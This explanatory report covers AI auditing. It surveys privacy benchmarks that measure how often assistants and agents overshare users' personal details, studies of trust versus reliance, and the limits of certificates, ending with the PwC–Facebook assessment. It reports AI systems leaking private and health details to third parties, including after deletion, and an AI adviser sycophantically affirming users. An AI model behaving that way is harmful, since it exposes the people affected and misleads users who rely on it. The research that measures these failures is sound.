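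Without differential privacy, a supplier has no proven upper limit on how much its model leaks for the auditor to check. The auditor can show that the model leaks personal data, or that it withstood certain attacks on a certain date, but cannot show that it is private.

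## Can an audit tell whether sharing information was appropriate?

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to email her manager and move Thursday's meeting. The assistant searches her messages, finds one from a hospital, and tells the manager that she has an oncology appointment that day. She may not have told even her family about it. An auditor who tested the model for memorised training data would find nothing wrong, because the appointment was never in that data. The assistant would also pass a check of access permissions, since the employee had allowed it to read her messages and send emails.

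Since 2023, researchers have built tests for this kind of breach. These tests are good at showing that assistants overshare, but someone first has to decide what counts as oversharing.

### Contextual integrity

Most of the tests draw on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that both collecting information and passing it on must suit the context. A patient who tells a paramedic about a heart condition therefore loses no privacy, even though the information is sensitive.

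The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which it passes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, stress that leaving out any of the five makes the analysis inconclusive. Changing one of them can change the verdict on the assistant's email:

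| Parameter | What happened | Changed to | Verdict after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The manager, whose own appointment it is | Appropriate: a reminder |
| Sender | The employee's assistant | The hospital's receptionist | Still inappropriate, and a breach of medical confidentiality |
| Recipient | Her manager | Her family doctor | Probably appropriate |
| Type of information | An oncology appointment | "Unavailable on Thursday" | Appropriate |
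| Transmission principle | Taken from private messages without asking | Sent after she approved the draft | Appropriate |

These verdicts rely on norms that are common in many workplaces, and the theory treats such norms as a starting point. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) explains that breaking one is a prima facie violation, which does not by itself make a practice wrong. The next step is to ask who gains and who loses from the new flow, how it affects values such as justice, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. If a hospital's software started sending doctors' notes to a pharmacist who had never seen them before, it would break an established norm. The hospital might still justify the change if the pharmacist caught dangerous drug combinations.

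### Turning the theory into a test

To build a test, researchers invent a user and fill the user's messages, calendar or stored memories with details. They choose a task and a recipient, then label which details the assistant should share and which it should withhold. After the assistant writes its message, a program or a second language model checks which details the message contains.

A good test measures both leaks, where the assistant shares something it should have withheld, and omissions, where it leaves out something the task needs. If the test measured only leaks, an assistant that never sent anything would get a perfect score.

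#### ConfAIde and PrivacyLens

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test with four tiers of difficulty. In the first, the model judges how sensitive people consider a type of information, and in the second, it judges whether a given use of that information would meet their expectations. In the third, a character knows a friend's secret and has a reason to reveal it, such as comforting someone with the same illness. In the fourth, colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins the meeting later, and the model has to write a summary for everyone present.

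GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with people's in the first tier (0.86) but only weakly in the third (0.10). In the fourth, GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, although the researchers had told both to protect privacy. The models were also less reliable than these averages suggest. In ten attempts at each of the 20 meetings, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings.

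In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behavior. They collected 493 examples of information sharing that would break a privacy norm and turned each into a short story and a simulated record of an assistant using tools such as email and a calendar. They asked each model whether sharing the information was acceptable, and separately had it write the final message.

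In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that sharing the information was unacceptable, but it leaked the information in 26%. Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost every question correctly and leaked in 38%. An auditor therefore learns very little about how a model will behave by asking about its principles.

#### CIMemories

Many assistants now remember details from earlier conversations, which gives them more to leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional users with an average of 147 personal details each. Every user has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Sharing the same detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

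The model attempted every task five times. The main measure was the share of a user's details that the model revealed at least once where it should not have. Completeness was the average share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Details wrongly revealed at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
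| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least but also left out the most. The models usually identified the right subject but shared too much about it, for example by giving a financial aid office financial details it did not need. Other errors involved an unrelated subject, as when a model in CIMemories told an emergency room about a patient's withheld year-end bonus. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, had illustrated the theory with a similar example, observing that it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition in a medical setting, but not one's salary.

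The risk that an assistant reveals a private detail grows with use. If it has a probability *p* of revealing the detail each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% risk per message becomes a 33% risk over 40 messages. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with a single attempt at each. A short audit can therefore make an assistant look much safer than it will be for someone who uses it every day.

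*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the benchmark's released dataset has blank labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Agents with tools

The newest tests let agents work through whole tasks in several applications. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 agents 936 tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that connects it to its tools. These are five of the 12:

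| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to encourage agents to include too much, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. The comparisons are still informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 percentage points more often in one framework than in the other, so an audit of the model alone could not have predicted how either product would behave.

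The agents protected obvious secrets best. On average they leaked 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences and 77% of booking details, so an auditor who searched only for card numbers would underestimate the leakage. The employee's appointment falls between these extremes, because agents were relatively careful with medical conditions but leaked more from calendars than from any other source. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, found that systems are much worse at withholding information that looks relevant to the task than details that are clearly unrelated.

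*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios, also chosen to provoke leaks, and 12 of the agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. An agent's competence did not reliably indicate how well it avoided leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 97% of scenarios but leaked in 98%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81% and leaked in 14%.

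Simulated applications don't show what happens in products that people use. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika from outside in June and July 2026. The researchers created accounts for fictional people with unusual personal details, so any detail that reappeared must have come from the account's memory. The memories that users could inspect showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed some details, including ones about health and self-harm. In a smaller trial of Gemini's ability to send email, 31.9% of the stored details that the researchers tested reached an outside recipient.

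### Do instructions and training help?

Telling older models to respect privacy did little to reduce leaks. In PrivacyLens, such an instruction cut GPT-4's leak rate only from 26% to 25%. In ConfAIde, asking models to reason step by step made the leaks slightly worse. In CIMemories, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's violations, but the model also left out more of what the recipient needed.

Newer models respond better to privacy instructions. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that a privacy instruction cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% without increasing its omissions. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. Goel and Gurevych report that three simple measures each cut leaks by at least 33 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted the task, and also made the agents more useful. Reducing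 oversharing therefore does not have to make an agent less helpful.

Training can help too. Tamber and colleagues trained small models using people's judgements of which messages leaked or omitted something. One of them, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, went from leaking in 56% of cases to 29%, with slightly fewer omissions, but about two thirds of its messages still leaked or omitted something. *It Takes Two* (2026) used a different training method, which reduced a small Qwen model's violations on CIMemories from about 26% to below 5%.

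Training for other purposes can undo this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning that looks harmless, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken the model's ability to tell necessary details from inappropriate ones. If the supplier of the hospital's note-summarising software fine-tuned its model to write fuller summaries, an earlier privacy result might no longer hold.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

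All these rates depend on the labels for what an assistant should share. If the labels are wrong, even a precise leak rate has poor construct validity, because it measures how often the assistant departs from the labellers' views rather than from any real norm.

People often agree about clear cases. In ConfAIde's third tier, a majority of five crowdworkers favoured revealing the secret in only nine of 270 scenarios. In PrivacyLens, annotators' agreement on whether an information flow was privacy-sensitive had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers got many of these examples by asking people to think of violations, so high agreement was likely.

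Agreement was lower when people judged realistic messages. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people. Two people judging the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked something and 76% of the time on omissions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions. The annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of messages, so two people who marked that share at random would agree about 72% of the time.

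If two reasonable people disagree about roughly one message in five, an auditor cannot attribute a leak rate of 15% entirely to the assistant, because part of it may reflect who labelled the messages.

Several tests avoid the problem by dropping disputed cases. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labelled the details while playing three characters: one protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. CIMemories kept only unanimous labels, which left an average of about 56 of a user's 147 details (38%) unlabelled for each task. The approach is defensible for finding flagrant violations, and earlier studies had found that models mostly agree with people about privacy or are more cautious. But one model playing three characters is a poor substitute for three people, and dropping disputed cases leaves out those where an assistant most needs judgement.

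#### Cultures and workplaces

Models may also underestimate how much norms vary between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 situations in 90 societies, and found that the models severely underestimated the differences. The study covered everyday behaviour, such as kissing and flirting, so it does not show directly that models misjudge privacy norms. It is still a good reason not to let a model label a test meant for many countries. The norms in PrivacyLens come only from the United States.

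Professions also differ on what is appropriate to share. A doctor might think a manager should be told only that an employee is unfit for work, while a personnel officer might want the reason in order to arrange support. The annotators for *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, had all completed corporate privacy training, and their high agreement may partly reflect the rules they had learned. *CI-Work* acknowledges that privacy norms "follow a distribution rather than a single truth".

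#### Law, professional codes or the people affected

One proposal is to take norms for appropriate sharing from law. Guo and colleagues checked their labels against seven laws, including the GDPR and the American health privacy law HIPAA, so an auditor can cite a provision for each failure. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a lawful act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate privacy. They also regard crowdworkers' preferences as only a proxy for norms.

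Professional codes are closer to the norms of a particular setting. Shao and colleagues took some of their norms from the American Medical Association's code of ethics. Such a code suits the hospital's software well, but no professional code covers what a personal assistant may tell a user's sister.

Shao and colleagues also suggest that users could supply their own norms and test an agent before relying on it. This respects individual differences, but the information is often about someone other than the user. For example, the employee's messages also contain her colleagues' secrets, and she may be careless with them.

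Some flows may have no settled norm yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents work across many settings at once and help shape the norms there. Researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity needs revising, supplementing or replacing as a result.

An auditor can produce a useful finding without settling these disputes. Where law, professional practice and the people affected all agree, the auditor can mark a flow of information as right or wrong. Where they disagree, the assistant's best option may be to ask the user before sending anything, but tests that score only a final message cannot give it credit for asking.

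### Do audits use these tests?

The published schemes offer little sign that an audit can tell whether sharing information was appropriate. None of the VCIO specification's eight privacy indicators covers whether a system sends the right information to the right person, and the French software PANAME tests for leaks of training data. The Eticas indicator for data entered in a conversation comes closer, but it counts every disclosure as a failure, regardless of who receives the data.

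Goel and Gurevych propose disclosure testing as a safety check before release, which suggests it is not yet routine. Commercial auditors may already do it privately, since most of their reports go only to the client.

A hospital could add such a test to its own audit of an assistant. It could ask patients, clinicians and its privacy officer to label a few hundred realistic information flows, then run each task several times in the finished product with invented patients. To pass, the assistant might have to send none of the details that all three marked as inappropriate and include at least 95% of those they all marked as necessary.

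## Is trust something an audit can measure?

An auditor can measure how much people say they trust an AI system and how often they follow its advice. Neither measurement shows whether the system deserves their trust. Most audit frameworks avoid this problem by examining the system's properties instead.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a doctor reads the hospital software's summary of a patient's notes and prescribes a drug without opening the notes. The doctor is relying on the software, which is behaviour others can observe. The doctor may also trust the software, expecting the summary to be right while knowing that a missed allergy could harm the patient. But a doctor who distrusts the software may still rely on it because 40 patients are waiting. Trustworthiness depends on the qualities of the software and its supplier, not on the doctor's opinion of them.

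*Before and beyond trust* applies the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust to medical AI. In that account, people who trust someone believe that the person has both the skill to do the job and goodwill towards them, and depending on that goodwill makes them vulnerable. Baier also observed that people cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, because they either trust the speaker already or want a reason. Asking for trust can backfire, as it did with care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' records.

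The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that an auditor cannot produce trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. A good audit can show whether someone is trustworthy, which gives people a reason to trust them or not. O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) summarises the best-known model of what makes someone trustworthy, by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In this model, trust depends on how people perceive someone's ability, benevolence and integrity. For the hospital's supplier, ability means producing accurate summaries, benevolence means caring about patients as well as sales, and integrity means keeping to sound principles, such as honouring its promise to delete notes.

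An auditor can test ability and can check integrity by comparing the supplier's promises with its records. Benevolence is harder to assess because it concerns motives. The best evidence is probably what the supplier did when protecting patients cost it money. Lee and See later adapted the model to machines, replacing the three qualities with what the machine does, how it works and why its designers built it.

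### Can people trust an AI system at all?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust, all of which require confidence in the other party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. The rational account requires nothing more, so under it trust is only a prediction. The affective account adds that the trusted party acts out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that it has a commitment others can hold it responsible for.

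On the last two accounts, a breach of trust is a betrayal. A lift that breaks down disappoints people but does not betray them. Ryan also describes a sexist employer who treats female staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The staff can rely on this treatment, but they would be wrong to call the employer trustworthy. AI has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, so it satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan considers a form of reliance. He also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it.

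*Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics, points out that people routinely say they trust their cars, and that anyone who thinks they are all mistaken has to explain why. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises an alternative theory from Simion and Kelp, in which trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. In their view, goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not essential to it.

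*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that trust in AI is always trust that the system will keep to a particular contract, explicit or implicit, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. An example of a contract is "The summary includes every recorded allergy." A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it will fail.

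Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If doctors trust the software because its screens look professional, their trust is unwarranted even if the summaries are excellent. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The hospital could try this with invented patients and a version of the software that leaves allergies out of its summaries. If doctors use both versions and trust them equally, something other than accuracy is causing their trust.

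Ryan could accept all this and still call it reliance rather than trust. For an audit, the choice of word matters less than stating the commitment and who is accountable for it when the software fails.

### Replacing trust with a list of characteristics

Audit frameworks such as ALTAI and NIST's are neutral in this dispute because they replace trust with a list of characteristics to check. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each of the seven requirements behind ALTAI could specify a contract, with its own explanations and tests.

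This substitution is well justified, since O'Neill's argument is also a reason for auditors to assess trustworthiness. But the auditor never finds out whether people trust the system, or whether their reasons relate to the listed characteristics. The lists also cover benevolence much less well than ability and integrity, which they address through items such as accuracy and accountability. A supplier could do well on most items while designing its software mainly to sell the hospital more services.

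### The dispute over the EU AI Act

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the 2021 proposal for the Act made a similar substitution by conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal was meant to promote the use of AI by making it trustworthy. It required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and any remaining risks had to be acceptable. The final Act still requires that someone judge the remaining risks acceptable.

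Laux and colleagues object partly to who makes that judgement. Under the proposal it was mostly the developers, who profit from selling the system and may see the risks quite differently from citizens. They also argue that a yes-or-no decision before sale cannot settle whether a system is trustworthy, because trustworthiness has to be established and maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

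Calling a system trustworthy by law also blurs the difference between whether people trust it and whether they should. For example, a promise that a human is involved in each decision tends to raise trust, even if that person has almost no influence on the outcome. Trust also varies between uses that the law treats alike. A Japanese study found that people initially trusted government chatbots less for questions about parental support than for those about sorting waste, though the proposal classed neither use as high-risk.

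Laux and colleagues reviewed nine empirical papers on what affects citizens' trust in public institutions' use of AI. None had participants from the EU, which limits the evidence behind this critique.

Ho and Caals (2024) defend the Act's approach in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*. Nobody has time to investigate every system they depend on, so the Act divides the work among developers, the organisations that use their systems, and regulators. Legal requirements then serve as proxies for trustworthiness, so a patient no more has to inspect the note-summarising software than the pharmacy. Ho and Caals add that where the standard proxies would be inadequate, the Act provides for supervised trials in regulatory "sandboxes" and in real-world conditions.

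This explains well why a law has to use proxies, but it answers Laux and colleagues less well, because Ho and Caals would also judge the Act's success by the proxies written into it. That method would not reveal whether the proxies were poor. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. An auditor who applies the Act can therefore report that a system meets the Act's requirements, but should not present this as a finding about trust.

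### Asking people whether they trust AI

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. The most common one in research on AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust. Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one continuum, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

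Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust form a single scale by having 1,485 participants observe and rate interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The ratings fit better when trust and distrust were treated as two separate factors, so someone can strongly trust and strongly distrust an AI at the same time.

Averaging trust and distrust ratings into one score hides the difference between mixed feelings and no strong feelings. Suppose a doctor rates every statement 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, because the software is usually excellent but its rare errors are frightening. With the distrust ratings reversed, the doctor's average is 4.3. A colleague with no strong feelings who rates every statement 4 averages 4.0. The scores are almost the same, but the first doctor has a specific worry that an auditor should investigate.

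Even a well-designed questionnaire does not show what people will do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, with 572 participants. Those making decisions chose how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The decision-makers rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations.

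Their donations hardly reflected this. The average was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In 87% of conversations, the AI affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative. An auditor who used such ratings as a criterion might therefore give developers a reason to make their systems more flattering.

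People can also rely on AI that they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI either.

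Population surveys reach far more people but are even less specific. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone in the 90% may still have good reason to distrust a doctor who treated them badly. Laux and colleagues make the same complaint about AI surveys, where respondents might have to say whether they trust "the AI science community" as a whole.

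The news can affect survey answers too. In an American survey by Zhang and Dafoe, Facebook was the least trusted of the institutions that might develop or manage AI, but the survey took place shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. A hospital could learn from a national survey that patients are likely to be wary of AI, but not whether they are right to be wary of the hospital's own software.

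### Observing how people use AI advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on it in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found little agreement on how to measure it. These are the main measures:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's advice | Whether the advice was right |
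| Switch rate | Cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Wrong advice followed, and correct advice rejected | What the person would have decided alone |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right | Cases in which the two agreed from the start |
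| Relative self-reliance | Cases in which the person was right at first and did not give in to wrong advice | Cases in which the two agreed from the start |
| Final accuracy | Right decisions | Whether people used judgement or simply followed the AI |

The measures that depend on a first answer require people to decide before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments included this step, but a busy doctor will usually read the summary first. The participants were also mostly unlike doctors, since 20 experiments used novices. Seven experiments used a simulated AI.

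Records from real products avoid some of these problems but have their own gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a chat log shows what a user typed next but little about what the user believed or later decided.

### When less reliance is better

Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases with two possible answers each and is right in 80 of them. Anyone who rejects its answer automatically chooses the other one. The hospital then adds a warning that tells users which kinds of case the AI often gets wrong:

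| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 16 | 6 |
| Total advice followed | 92 | 78 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 4 | 14 |
| Right final answers | 76 + 4 = 80 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

After the warning, reliance fell from 92 cases to 78, and the number of right answers rose from 80 to 86. Before it, users did no better than if they had accepted every answer. An auditor who measured trust by reliance and rewarded greater trust would prefer the result before the warning, when users got fewer answers right.

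Rewarding lower reliance would not work either. A vague warning that "AI can make mistakes" might lead users to follow only three quarters of all advice, right or wrong. They would follow 60 correct suggestions and 15 wrong ones, and end up with 65 right answers. Their total reliance of 75 would be close to the 78 in the successful case, but they would make 21 more errors.

The auditor therefore needs two rates: how often users follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. For two-option cases, they combine as follows:

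final accuracy = (AI accuracy × share of correct advice followed) + (AI error rate × share of wrong advice overridden)

After the specific warning, the formula gives (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86. It counts all errors equally, but six missed allergies are worse than 14 misspelt names, so an auditor should also report which errors remain.

### Does more information help people spot errors?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people more of an AI's reasoning improves their reliance on it. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had set the correct answers. Each participant assessed 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

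One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, a written explanation, or both. Scaled to 100 decisions, the results were:

| What participants saw | Correct advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice followed (of 25) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 15.9 | 63.1 |
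| With an explanation | 53.9 | 15.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 16.1 | 66.9 |

The last column shows that people made more right decisions when they had more information. The other columns show that they also followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their decisions improved because most of the advice was good, not because they had become better at spotting the errors. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the first and last groups would both have been right in about 56% of cases.

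The separate verdicts had the clearest downside, as people who saw them overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. When the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had ensured that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When the two conflicted, people's decisions did not change. Explanations led to a statistically significant increase in right decisions, but Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

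Every group also did worse than the AI alone, which was right in 75% of cases. This is common. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers instead check only whether people with AI do better than people without it. People can pass that test by following the AI blindly, as long as the AI is better than they are.

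The car experiment is limited evidence about trust because participants received a fixed £2.50 and lost nothing by misjudging a price. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, so by their definition the experiment measured reliance that involved hardly any trust.

Other interventions have had mixed results. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately when the design made them think before accepting advice or gave them a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and people relied on AI less appropriately when tasks were harder.

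The hospital could run its own test by giving doctors 100 summaries of invented patients' notes, 20 of them with planted errors, and recording both rates. Doctors would probably do better on this test than in practice, because finding an error in every fifth summary will keep them more alert than meeting one a month. Planting errors more rarely would be more realistic but would require many more summaries.

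Such a test is possible only because the auditor knows which summaries are wrong. The people deciding how much of £97 to give to charity had no correct answer, so an auditor could record whether they followed the advice but not judge whether they should have.

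## Do audits and certificates give people good reason to trust AI?

Doctors who can't easily spot a wrong summary, and patients who never see one, have to depend on someone else's check. A certificate for the hospital's software might raise their trust, and it might also give them better grounds for it by providing accurate information about the software. Either can happen without the other. An impressive seal on untested software would raise trust without good reason. A rigorous audit won't affect anyone's trust if the supplier keeps it private.

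### Do labels and seals raise trust?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 others. In the survey, labels significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and the effect was stronger in high-stakes ones. The interviewees thought that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection in particular.

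By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust. The exception was people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. They also trusted the AI more, though some of them may simply be trusting people.

One proposed explanation for such conflicts is a "trust tipping point", where a label's effect depends on how trustworthy the system already seems. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), labels raise trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness and add nothing above it, which would mean that only the less trustworthy systems gain trust from a label. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) instead describes labels as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and less effective at both extremes.

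OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study *Certified But Imperfect*, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects shrank once they had used the system.

That is only partly reassuring for the hospital. Doctors would be least watchful in their first weeks with the software, when they know least about it. They will quickly learn how far to trust it if it makes mistakes every day, but much more slowly if it omits an allergy once a month.

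A single word can affect people's impressions of AI. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to how they judged three specific scenarios. But people who read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent, although they had learned nothing about anyone's motives and no auditor had examined anything.

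### Can people tell a demanding certificate from an empty one?

A certificate is informative only if unsound products find it harder to get than sound ones. Suppose 100 products are on sale and half of them are sound. Three certifiers assess them all:

| Certificate | Sound products that pass (of 50) | Unsound products that pass (of 50) | Chance that a certified product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
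| Demanding | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Lenient | 48 | 30 | 62% |
| Empty | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Without any certificate, a buyer would have a 50% chance of picking a sound product. The empty certificate leaves that chance unchanged, so any trust it adds is unwarranted. The three seals could look identical, and a buyer who sees only the seal does not know how many unsound products passed.

The experiments give little sign that people can tell when a certificate is a good reason to trust an AI system. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood those seals least. In a German experiment with 203 participants, the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness most. The certificate's criteria and how often the certifier repeated the check had only a moderate effect.

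Judging a certificate by its issuer is sensible when the issuer has a good record, since few patients could judge the criteria themselves. But a weak assessment can then persuade patients because a respected organization issued it.

Weak certificates can also hurt honest competitors. In one series of three studies, people who had seen labelled AI systems trusted unlabelled ones less. A careful supplier that declined to buy a meaningless certificate could lose customers to a careless supplier that bought one.

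### The privacy assessments of Facebook

PwC, one of the best-known accounting firms to issue such assessments, reviewed Facebook's privacy programme for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and gave assurance that turned out to be badly misplaced. The case is well documented, although it involved a social media platform and not an AI model.

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Under the resulting order, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to maintain a privacy programme and obtain an independent assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, whom the FTC had to approve.

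In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough throughout to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

In December 2015, ten months into that period, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected the data through a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect information about users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

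Facebook removed the app, demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data, and accepted their written assurances that they had. It did not tell the people affected until 2018, after the story had become a scandal. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate that year that the company had not informed the FTC either, because it considered the case closed.

An assessor could miss this because privacy controls can operate exactly as described and still fail to protect anyone. Facebook's managers described the company's controls and asserted that they were effective, and PwC examined that assertion and tested the controls. Facebook required developers to agree to its data rules, and Kogan had agreed. It also had a process for dealing with developers who broke the rules, and had used it. An assessor could confirm both facts without checking whether the data still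 existed, which would have required evidence beyond what management provided.

The FTC published only a heavily redacted version of the assessment, so outsiders can't see every test PwC ran or what Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. In PwC's defence, most of the data was collected before the period it assessed, and Facebook had since restricted access to friends' data. "Reasonable assurance" is also not a guarantee. But during the two years PwC assessed, Facebook discovered the misuse and failed to verify that the data had been deleted.

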